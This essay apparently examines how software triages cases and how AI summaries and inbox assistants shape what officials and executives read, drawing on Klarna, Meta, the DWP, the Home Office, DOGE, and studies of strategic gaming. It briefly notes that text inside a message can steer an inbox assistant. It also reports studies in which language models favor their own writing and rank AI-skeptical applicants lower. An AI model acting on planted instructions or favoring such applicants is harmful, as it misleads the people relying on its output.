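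Suppose a retailer handles refund claims this way. A wrong decision costs $200, and a person's time costs $8 per claim.

| Claim | Software's chance of error | Software's expected loss | Person's chance of error | Person's expected loss plus time | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine return | 2% | $4 | 5% | $18 | Software |
| Unclear receipt | 8% | $16 | 5% | $18 | Software |
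| Disputed damage | 20% | $40 | 5% | $18 | Person |
| No evidence either way | 30% | $60 | 40% | $88 | Software |

A person would make fewer mistakes than the software on the unclear receipt, but the difference would be too small to justify the time. The claim without evidence is the hardest for the software, but a person would do even worse, so a simpler rule that sends people whatever the software is least sure about would waste their time on it. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) shows that, for a given model and a given share of cases sent to people, the best policy depends on the difference between the model's error and the person's error in each case.

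Who decides a claim also depends on whose losses the retailer counts. If a wrong decision costs the customer $200 but the retailer counts only $50 of it, then by its count a person's decision on the disputed damage costs $10.50 and the software's costs $10. The claim therefore stays with the software, even though it is four times as likely to get it wrong.

The rule fails when the software is wrong but estimates a low chance of error. Suppose a batch of chargers has a new fault, and the software misclassifies it as damage by the customer. It estimates a 2% chance of error on these claims, but the real chance is 60%. If 50 such claims arrive, the rule leaves them all to the software, which wrongly refuses about 30, at a cost of $6,000. Sending all 50 to people would have cost $900, and the rule would have done so if the estimate had been even 10%. Better staff would not help, because they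 never see the claims. If the retailer also sent staff a random 5% of the claims the software kept, they would see two or three of the faulty chargers, which might not be enough for anyone to notice a pattern.

The estimate of the person's accuracy can also be wrong. It usually comes from past decisions, and a reviewer whose caseload has since doubled will probably make more mistakes. According to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), an expert may also have information that the model lacks, perhaps for privacy reasons, which makes it hard to identify which cases to defer. Software could learn from old cases that Allegheny's hotline workers, who had heard the caller, often improve on the score, but it would have difficulty identifying the calls in which they had heard something important.

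### Support tickets and chatbots

Customer service and IT departments usually route requests by intent. Software predicts what the person wants and assigns the message a category, such as "billing" or "cancellation", and each category belongs to a team. The message "you charged me again after I canceled" fits both. The billing team can refund the customer, while the cancellation team may only be able to offer her a discount to stay. If the first team passes her on, she may also have to wait in a second queue.

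A company can also route questions by how much each customer is worth to it. Suppose it puts the cost of a wrong answer at $2,000 for a large business account and $20 for a household, with the same 5% human error rate and $8 of staff time as before. The rule then sends the business customer's question to a person when the software's chance of error exceeds 5.4%, but the household's only when it exceeds 45%. Poorer customers can therefore get the chatbot more often without anyone writing a rule that singles them out.

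Many companies make customers talk to a chatbot before they can reach a human agent. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, claimed that chatbots handled two-thirds of its customer service conversations within their first month and did the work of 700 agents, according to Gizmodo. A figure like two-thirds can be misleading if the company counts every conversation that no human agent joined, because that includes customers who gave up as well as those whose problems the chatbot solved.

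In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that he thought it critical to make clear to customers that they could always have a human if they wanted one. The company was testing remote workers who could log in for shifts much as Uber drivers do, and hoped they would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

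This was only a partial return to human agents. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first", and in November 2025 the company claimed that its AI agent did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that Klarna has since resumed recruiting people for complex cases. *AI Power at Tempo* (2026), a Columbia University paper on how ranking, routing and queues shape choices in advance, counts Klarna's automation as a failure. That seems too simple, since Klarna kept the chatbot as the first stop and promised customers a better way to get past it. Klarna's figures are self-reported and measure how much work the software did, not how many customers who wanted a person reached one.

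### Meta's product reviews

For years, people at Meta reviewed nearly every new feature for risks to users' privacy and safety. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and what to do about them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new risks or those where the team asked for it.

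Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", although the documents showed it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He explained that people write the rules in advance, and software applies them and sends people any issue that it flags or that the rules do not cover.

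Both accounts could be accurate, because people can write every rule while no person looks at a particular product. Much then depends on the questionnaire, which is answered by the team that wants to launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. If a team does not realize that a feature could reveal where teenagers are, its answers will describe a low-risk product. The system would approve it for the same reason that the retailer's software kept the faulty chargers.

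In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reports that Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for product, attributed the cuts to technology that could now handle routine work.

In Meta's latest account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) writes that the company carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that in most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy. The goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti gives no percentage, so 90% remains a figure from the 2025 plan, not a measured result. He also doesn't specify whether experts check every review or only a sample, which matters because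 90% of 20,000 reviews a year would be 18,000. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions, and its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission requires independent audits every other year until 2039.

### Letters to a benefits office

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses software to sort letters that do not come on its own forms. The software scans about 25,000 documents a day, according to the department's public record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. It removes personal details, and then a model checks for signs of vulnerability, such as financial hardship, domestic violence or suicide. Letters with such signs go on a daily list, which trained staff assess before alerting a benefit team or a specialist. The software gives each remaining letter one of nine subject labels, which staff use to send it to the right benefit team.

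Suppose a woman reports a new address because she has fled a violent partner. If the scanner detects the violence, her letter goes on the daily list. If not, it may be labeled "change of address" and go to someone who updates her record. DWP's existing casework continues alongside the tool, so that person may still notice the violence.

Developers did limited testing of the tool, using at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. The model made no errors on the test set, but getting 15 out of 15 right for a theme is compatible with a miss rate as high as about 22%, and the developers used the same kinds of documents to set its thresholds. Staff then checked its output daily in live use and adjusted the thresholds further, but the record includes no error rates.

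A related tool flags urgent messages among the roughly two million a month that people send through their online Universal Credit accounts. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* reports a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for 2024. Case managers therefore see more than five false flags for each correct one, and the tool misses about a fifth of the urgent messages. It may miss more, because the staff who labeled the training data looked only at messages that contained certain keywords, so an urgent message without them could count as correctly ignored.

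That tool is safer than its accuracy suggests because case managers still review every message and can add or remove flags. The flags affect only the order in which they read the messages.

### Stroke alerts

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and doctors can remove it by threading a device through the blood vessels. Removal is urgent, but first a radiologist has to read the scan and tell a neurologist, who calls in the team that removes the clot. Viz.ai sells software that checks the scan for a blocked artery and sends an alert to all these people's phones, with the images and a group chat. The neurologist and the removal team no longer have to wait for another specialist to tell them about the scan.

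Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software that alerts clinicians to large vessel occlusions at four Houston stroke centers. They switched on the alerts at one center at a time, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. Among 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from about 100 minutes. The alert went to the people responsible for the next steps, who could prepare at the same time, whereas faster reports in the LungIMPACT trial mostly got patients into the queue for a CT sooner.

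The benefit to patients is less certain. Disability after 90 days did not differ significantly, though the trial was probably too small to detect the effect of saving 11 minutes. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than that saving would be expected to produce, and the researchers could not explain it. Because the trial included only patients who had the procedure, it can't show how often the software missed a blockage that nobody else caught, or how much time staff spent on false alarms.

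Karamchandani and colleagues examined that problem in 3,851 patients across a large North Carolina health system. The software missed 48 of 220 blockages in the main arteries it checked, and 61% of its alerts were correct. They warned doctors not to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the arteries were clear. According to UC Davis Health's *New AI technology helps physicians quickly identify stroke* (2024), its physicians still review every scan, so a patient the software misses can still reach a specialist the usual way.

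The alert works only if people respond to it. *Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms* (Ebirim, Le and Samaha, 2026), a follow-up to the Houston trial, found that each additional chat comment per patient was associated with saving a further 2.6 minutes, while the number of users made no clear difference. Busier chats may also be a sign of better-organized teams.

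Routing between hospitals may save more time, but the evidence is weaker. A small California hospital that sends stroke patients to UC Davis cut the time before transfer from 202 minutes to 113, according to AuntMinnie's *Viz.ai highlights study results presented at ISC 2026*. As part of the same effort, the hospital also adopted standard transfer procedures and partnered with a larger center, so the software can't account for all of the reduction. *CATalyze-AI*, a before-and-after study of another company's stroke software, found almost no change in its main measure, the time from arrival to the transfer request, though patients reached the procedure about 31 minutes sooner.

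### Getting back to a person

People rarely see how software has routed them, so they cannot easily object. A Klarna customer may know that she is talking to a chatbot, but not which category it gave her problem. Someone who writes to DWP is not told how the letter was labelled, and the department's record lists appeals as not applicable because the tool does not affect anyone's benefit payments. A Facebook user sees a new feature without learning whether a person reviewed its risks.

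Escalation rules, which set out when a case must go to a person, can make up for some of this. A company can escalate when a customer asks, when a message mentions self-harm, when a large sum is at stake, or after the chatbot has failed twice. A request for a person is especially useful because it brings in information the software lacks. The customer with the faulty charger knows she did not break it, however confident the software is. Some people will ask only because they dislike chatbots, which takes up staff time. Others with serious problems will never ask, so a company needs the other triggers as well.

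Customers should be able to reach a person without depending on the software they are trying to get past. A chatbot that recognizes 90% of requests for a person may misread the same customer's wording every time, whereas if its mistakes were random, asking twice would work 99% of the time. A button that always leads to a person avoids this problem.

The person who receives an escalated case also needs the authority to change the result. If a retailer escalates a $400 complaint to a clerk who can approve only $50, the customer can talk to someone but still needs a supervisor.

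## How AI summaries and inbox assistants choose what executives and officials read

After a case reaches the right person, software may still determine what she reads about it. An official with ten minutes to read a forty-page report will probably read a one-page summary instead, and most of what she knows about the report will come from that page. This is also what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption, because she receives conclusions without the evidence behind them. The missing evidence is harder to notice when she reads a page of fluent prose than when she sees only a score of 83.

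### The choices inside a summary

If a hospital's chief executive asks an AI system for a one-page summary of this year's staff complaints, the system can use only the documents it has. If the exit interviews are stored elsewhere, the page will leave out what departing staff said in them. The system may also process only the first part of a long file, and it includes only some of the points from what it processes.

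An AI summary merges separate points. If twelve nurses wrote that one ward is short of staff at night and a hundred people complained about parking, the summary might report 112 comments about "working conditions." The wording matters too, since "staff raised concerns about night cover" and "nurses fear a patient will die" could describe the same twelve comments. So does the order, because an executive who stops after two paragraphs will miss the rest.

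Dropped points are the hardest errors to notice in an AI summary, because the executive can check a wrong sentence against the source but may not know that something is missing. Small losses also add up. If five facts in the files would change her decision, and the software has an independent 90% chance of keeping each one, she will see all five only about 59% of the time.

Interview researchers do similar work by hand when they sort what people said into themes. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers found nine themes, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o found six each. A third of the human themes appeared in neither model's list. The researchers gave more weight to emotional distress and personal context, while the models gave more to systems and procedures. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic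 Analysis* (2026) also found that a model produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst.

Another analyst might also have found different themes, so these comparisons do not prove the models wrong. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators preferred the model's codes (short labels for single passages) to human ones 61% of the time, without knowing which were which. But a model can label passages well and still lose topics when it groups them.

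### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum cases. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarizes official information about applicants' home countries. Asylum Case Summarisation summarizes the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages, for the caseworker who decides the claim.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools in 2024. Caseworkers with the interview summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. They logged 334 cases, and the comparison group logged 95. Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or left out information.

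Reviewers found decisions of similar quality in both groups, but this is weak evidence about unchecked summaries, because the specialists had already removed the bad ones. Only 26 people answered the survey. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

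None of the caseworkers the Home Office interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because the AI recommendations in the resume experiment sometimes swayed people who had called them unimportant.

The tool went into general use in April 2026, and specialists now check only a sample of its summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from the department's replies to freedom-of-information requests that they had checked 203 summaries, passed 139 and failed 45 (22%). If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would be between about 17% and 28%. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization that campaigns to ban these tools, puts the share of summaries checked at 0.3%. The total number of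 summaries is not public, but Illingworth gets about the same share using the department's average monthly caseload.

Open Rights Group may be right to conclude that errors are more common now than in the pilot, but the two rates measure different things. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that lacked information. Now a summary fails only if they find it useless for getting oriented in the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, including whether it omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make it fail. A summary that left out an applicant's account of being tortured could therefore pass if the specialist still found it useful and factually consistent.

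Caseworkers are supposed to catch such omissions. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading. But someone who already knows the outline of a story can read all of it faster, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher. They might also have skimmed, and the pilot's self-reported timings cannot show whether they read faster or read less.

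Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, argue that a human signature does not solve the problem, because the caseworker reads AI-generated text before deciding. An earlier legal opinion, described in Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, similarly distinguishes tools that "create new text" from tools that index the source. An index with page references would save less time, but the caseworker would read the applicant's own words.

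The applicant is best placed to spot a missing fact. Illingworth reports that applicants may correct their interview record but cannot see the summary, and that the next minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that the department does not specifically tell them about the AI. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) gives the Home Office's position that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them find their way through interview records and policy. It also reports that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections.

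### Themes in public consultations

The British government may receive thousands of replies when it invites the public to comment on a proposed change. Consult, a tool built by the government's AI team, sorts them by theme. It first proposes a list of themes for each question, based on all the replies, and officials revise the list. A language model then assigns each reply to one or more themes, and people can correct the result.

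Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), who work on Consult, tested how well it assigns themes to replies in a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures (*Consult Evaluation*). Reviewers left the assigned themes unchanged for 60% of replies. The average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added themes, was 0.76 out of 1. If Consult assigned themes A and B to a reply and the reviewer thought it should have A, B and C, that reply would score 0.8. In an earlier test, comparing two human reviewers' themes gave a score of 0.81.

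The Scottish reviewers saw Consult's themes before giving their own view and took a median of 23 seconds per reply, so they may have agreed more often than they would have with a blank form. Their corrections had little effect on how most themes ranked, and the evaluation calls the overall effect negligible. But on the question it uses as an illustration, Consult's most common theme fell to second, and on four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. A minister who asks only for the public's main concern could therefore get a different answer depending on whether the themes had been corrected.

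Reviewers labelled replies that fit no theme "Other" 793 times, while Consult used the label 47 times. In 32% of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they were replacing Consult's label "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded some people with an unusual reason as having given none.

Reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake or to record a negative tone. They later said that most of these replies would have fitted Consult's original long list of themes, which the tool had condensed before they revised it, and that they should have changed its proposals less. They did split one merged theme, "all protected characteristics" (such as age, sex and disability), which would have hidden a lot of detail, into separate themes.

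The government made a stronger claim after a 2025 review of the water industry. According to its press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. It agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The two percentages are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to match. A tool that independently matched each group 60% of the time would match at least one of them 84% of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and still favor Consult, which scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 for the groups against each other.

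Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which would cover about 3,400 responses at the Scottish pace. That may be enough to catch a theme that is wrong throughout, but not to catch a single reply that raises something new. Officials who work by hand can miss such replies too, because they often draw up their themes from a sample.

The format of a response also affected who read it. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, reported that many companies, regulators and campaign groups sent long documents by email or post, and that experts read these individually. Members of the public mostly answered questionnaires, and Consult helped sort their written answers into themes. Someone who wanted an expert to read her whole argument would have done better to write a letter. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that, as of September 2026,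 the government was using Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider rollout in 2027.

### Summaries that change the emphasis

A summary can keep the right points and still mislead through its wording. "The drug reduces pain" sounds more certain than "the drug reduced pain in 40 patients." In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 made the findings broader than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as those written by people to contain broad generalizations, and asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. Newer models may do better, but officials should check how many people a study covered before relying on a summary of it.

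In a 2025 study, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested whether a person's gender changes how AI models summarize their care records. He used the records of 617 older people from a London council, swapped the gender in each, and had models summarize both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma described men's health problems in stronger terms, using words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so two councils with identical records could get different pictures of need if they used different models. The study did not measure whether the wording affected the care anyone received.

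Also in 2025, Abeer Alessa and colleagues used product reviews to test whether summaries affect readers' choices. People said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a model's summary of a review and 52% of the time after reading the review itself. Only about 70 people took part, and buying a headset is very different from deciding on a care package. Still, the summaries changed people's choices, which the studies of wording could not show.

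### Contracts, regulations and grants

In 2025, the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit set up by the Trump administration, used language models to identify things for the government to end. Their answers summarized each item and also determined whether it went on a list.

One tool reviewed contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the tool gave its AI model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages, and marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation. The model also listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the code, acknowledged mistakes and said people were supposed to check the list.

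ProPublica found that the department had canceled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, though officials might have ended some of them even without the flags.

The Washington Post reported in July 2025 on a DOGE plan to use an AI tool to identify which of about 200,000 federal regulations the law no longer required. The aim was to eliminate half of the regulations. According to internal documents describing the plan, the housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules. An unnamed employee there alleged that the tool had misread the law in places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

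An agency's lawyers normally have to make a case for repealing a rule, but once the tool lists a rule for removal, somebody may have to make a case for keeping it. Lawyers short of time will probably let many of the tool's answers stand, as overloaded reviewers do with triage scores.

In April 2025, the government canceled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants. Records from the resulting lawsuits show that DOGE staff put short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. They asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Descriptions and answers this short could convey little about each project.

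The recipients alleged that the government had punished them for their views. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked some of the cancellations, finding that members of the Authors Guild would probably succeed with that argument. The records include the prompt and the answers, but they do not by themselves establish how far the answers decided which grants ended, rather than giving reasons for cuts that staff already wanted.

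### What an inbox assistant marks as important

Email software was ranking messages long before language models began summarizing them. Google engineers Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater described an early version in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (2010). It estimated the chance that a user would act on a message soon after it arrived, for example by opening or answering it. Its signals included how often the user read mail from that sender, what words the message contained, and whether the user had already taken part in the conversation. Google found that its employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time on email.

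Software that ranks messages by how likely the recipient is to act on them is predicting habit, which is easier to measure than importance. Suppose an executive acts on 70% of her finance director's messages and 2% of messages from strangers, and the software highlights any message it scores above 30%. An engineer she has never met writes that a part is cracking. If the software relies mostly on the sender, his message scores close to 2% and appears below dozens of routine updates. She would have answered it at once if she had read it, but the software had no record that could show this.

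Language models can consider a message's content, so the engineer has a better chance today. Microsoft's Copilot can mark Outlook messages as high or low priority, and users can name people and topics that matter to them. When Google announced its AI Inbox in January 2026, it said the feature would pick out to-dos and identify important people from signals such as whom the user emails often, who is in their contacts, and relationships inferred from their messages. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse, introduced in September 2025, prepares a morning briefing and can draw on a connected mailbox and calendar.

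Inbox assistants favor existing relationships. Messages from new contacts, junior staff and people who describe a serious problem politely are the most likely to be ranked low or left out. Text inside a message can also influence the assistant that processes it. A briefing carries more risk than a ranked inbox, because a low-ranked message is still in the inbox, while an executive may have no sign that a message left out of a briefing was sent.

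Many officials have tried such tools, but it is less clear how many leaders depend on them. The government press release on Consult reports that Redbox, a British tool that summarized documents and drafted briefing notes, had 5,330 users at its peak. Development stopped partly because software companies had begun to include similar tools in products that officials already used. The release also cites a trial as evidence that Microsoft Copilot might save officials two weeks a year. These figures cover officials of all ranks and do not show how often senior officials read a summary instead of the document.

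### Chiefs of staff

Leaders relied on people to filter what they saw long before this software existed. A chief of staff decides which papers reach a minister, writes a covering note, and turns most visitors away. She may slant the information she passes on, as the manager in Pettigrew's study did for his board. The minister can ask her what she left out and why, and over several years can learn which subjects she plays down. A colleague who thinks she has buried something can tell the minister in person.

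An AI assistant will also answer a question about what it left out, but its explanation is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the summary. An office can, however, run the assistant again on the same documents with different instructions and compare the results, which it can't do with a chief of staff. To do so, the office must have kept the original documents and know the instructions. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office has refused to release the prompt for its asylum tool, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

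A minister chooses a chief of staff deliberately but may get an AI assistant through a software update. In *FAccT-Checked*, a review of 209 works on journalism and AI, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argue that editorial judgment is moving to language models in a similar way, through everyday routines rather than explicit policy. They interpret others' research and do not measure how much judgment has moved.

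An assistant's weaknesses also matter more when many offices use it. A chief of staff who ignores letters from prisoners keeps them from one minister, but if forty departments use an assistant with the same weakness, all forty ministers may miss the letters, and none would hear about them from a colleague.

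## How people being ranked adapt to the ranker

People who know or guess that software will sort their applications and messages tailor them to it. An applicant who suspects a keyword filter copies phrases from the job description, and a clerk who wants a quick answer marks a request urgent. A ranker that worked well on old records can do worse once people respond to it. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

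### When it pays to change the score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game with two moves. An organization announces a rule for whom it will accept, and each person then decides whether to change the attributes the rule uses. People make a change only if being accepted is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes. In the paper's example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose pupils. Parents could then fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

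Suppose an employer accepts everyone who scores 70 or more. Passing is worth 10 units of effort to each applicant, and raising a score takes 1 unit per point without making anyone better at the job. An applicant at 69 needs only 1 unit to pass, while an applicant at 60 needs 10 and breaks even. Hardt and colleagues assume that she stays at 60, but for simplicity this example assumes that she moves. Everyone from 60 to 69 then moves up to 70, and the employer can't tell them from the people who started there. An applicant at 59 would need 11 units, so she doesn't try.

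The employer can respond by raising the cut-off to 80. Only people who started at 70 or above will find it worthwhile to reach the new cut-off, so the employer again accepts exactly the people it wanted. But those who started between 70 and 79 now have to inflate their scores to get what they were already qualified for. With one applicant at each whole score, the results are:

| Cut-off | Lowest original score accepted | Unqualified people accepted | Spent by unqualified people | Spent by qualified people |
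| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 60 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 75 | 65 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Applicants spend a total of 55 in every row. A higher cut-off makes the employer more accurate, but it shifts the spending from applicants who were bluffing to applicants who were not. The applicant who started at 70 spends 10 to get something worth 10, so being accepted leaves her no better off than being rejected.

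Milli, Miller and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018). Once people respond to a rule, an institution that raises its cut-off to become more accurate also increases the expected burden on qualified people. Milli and colleagues suggest that institutions consider a compromise, such as the 75 in the table, instead of pursuing accuracy alone.

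The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to change their scores. Suppose each point takes 2 units of effort or money for some applicants, because they are writing in a second language or can't afford a coach. Raising their scores by more than five points isn't worth it to them, so with a cut-off of 80 the employer rejects those who started between 70 and 74, although they are as qualified as others it accepts. Milli and colleagues found that the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

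### Changes that improve the person

The changes people make to satisfy a ranker are often useful to the employer. An applicant who takes an accounting course to get past a filter, for example, also becomes a better candidate. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) separates this kind of effort from gaming and works out when a rule can encourage it. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) mentions certifications as a way to raise both the score and the chance of a good outcome.

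People near the cut-off have the strongest reason to manipulate the ranker. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), they choose manipulation, which is easier but might fail, over improvement, which is harder but certain to work. A ranker's scores may therefore be least reliable around the cut-off, where small differences decide who gets through.

Some changes affect only the score but make it more accurate. The accountant whose resume earned no credit from a keyword scorer could add the phrase "financial reporting". She would be writing for the software, but it would then score her correctly. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a platform censors an inoffensive post and its author has to change it to get it through. An employer that treated every such edit as cheating would mostly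 punish people its ranker had misjudged.

### Resumes written by the model that screens them

Applicants no longer have to guess keywords, because a language model can rewrite a resume in seconds, and the employer may be using the same model to screen it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this situation in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 resumes that people had written before language models were common. They had several models write new versions of the opening summary, and each model then chose between its own version and the person's, picking the one it judged stronger.

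After the researchers adjusted for measurable differences in the writing, the five larger models still picked their own summaries more often than the human-written ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means the model picked its own version about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%. A small model, Mistral-7B, had a gap of 28 points, and the smallest model tested showed no preference for its own summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently picked their own summaries even when human readers had judged the person's version better, though only three readers judged each set.

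"Self-preference" may not be quite the right name for this, since GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, and Llama 3.3 showed little preference between its own summaries and those of the other two models. The models may be responding partly to a polished style they share, in which case an applicant would benefit from using any good model, not only the employer's. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also finds a preference for particular models' writing, whatever the candidate's quality.

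Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. The model chose four of ten resumes, which included a human-written and a model-written version for each of five people. Without bias, it would choose two of each kind on average. Instead, the model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If those figures are ratios, the model-written versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. If they are gaps in percentage points, which is how the paper uses "more likely" elsewhere, they took about 2.6 to 3.5.

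Either effect would matter to a person who wrote her own resume, but the test gave the model little else to judge by. Both versions described the same person, and in the paired comparisons the model received only the summaries, without a job description. Differences in qualifications would count for more in a real applicant pool. The models tested are also old now.

Telling the model to ignore who wrote a resume cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 61 and Llama's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut them further, to 30 and 23. The vote's effect is less impressive than it looks, because replacing the two small models with coin tosses would still halve any gap, taking GPT-4o's from 82 to 41. The coin tosses would also make the ranker less accurate. If the model alone picked the better resume 96% of the time, the vote would pick it only 73% of the time.

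Applicants can adapt what they say as well as how they say it. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that several models favored resumes that expressed positive views of AI over otherwise matching ones. Most models ranked resumes that expressed skepticism of AI lower, although these were professional in tone and emphasized verification and human oversight. An employer that screened this way could reject the people most likely to check its software.

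### What happened to cover letters

A good cover letter used to be informative to employers partly because it took effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied short proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers also bid a price, usually between $30 and $250. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. The average proposal took only about a minute and a half, but workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

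Before language models, the average proposal scored 5.2 out of 18 for tailoring. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9, and among these, workers who spent more time had less tailored proposals. By 2024, the value of a better-tailored proposal had fallen to $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted a good result.

The researchers then simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. Workers in the top fifth by ability won jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth won them 14% more often. The actual effect was probably smaller, because the model was fitted to data from before language models and employers in the real market still gave some weight to proposals. Employers lost almost nothing in the simulation, because average wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for weaker hires. Workers bore most of the loss, particularly able ones who could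 not afford to bid low.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform before and after it launched its writing tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% overall, by about 70% for letters written with the tool and by about 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but people who still wrote their own probably lost out too, much as qualified applicants do when an employer raises its cut-off.

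Employers relied more on reputation instead, and the link between reputation and replies rose by 22%. Reputation is harder to fake, but newcomers don't have any. Freelancer.com also uses it to set the default order of bids, so a good letter had been one of the few ways a newcomer low in the list could stand out. Cui and colleagues found no evidence that overall hiring or wages changed in the months they studied.

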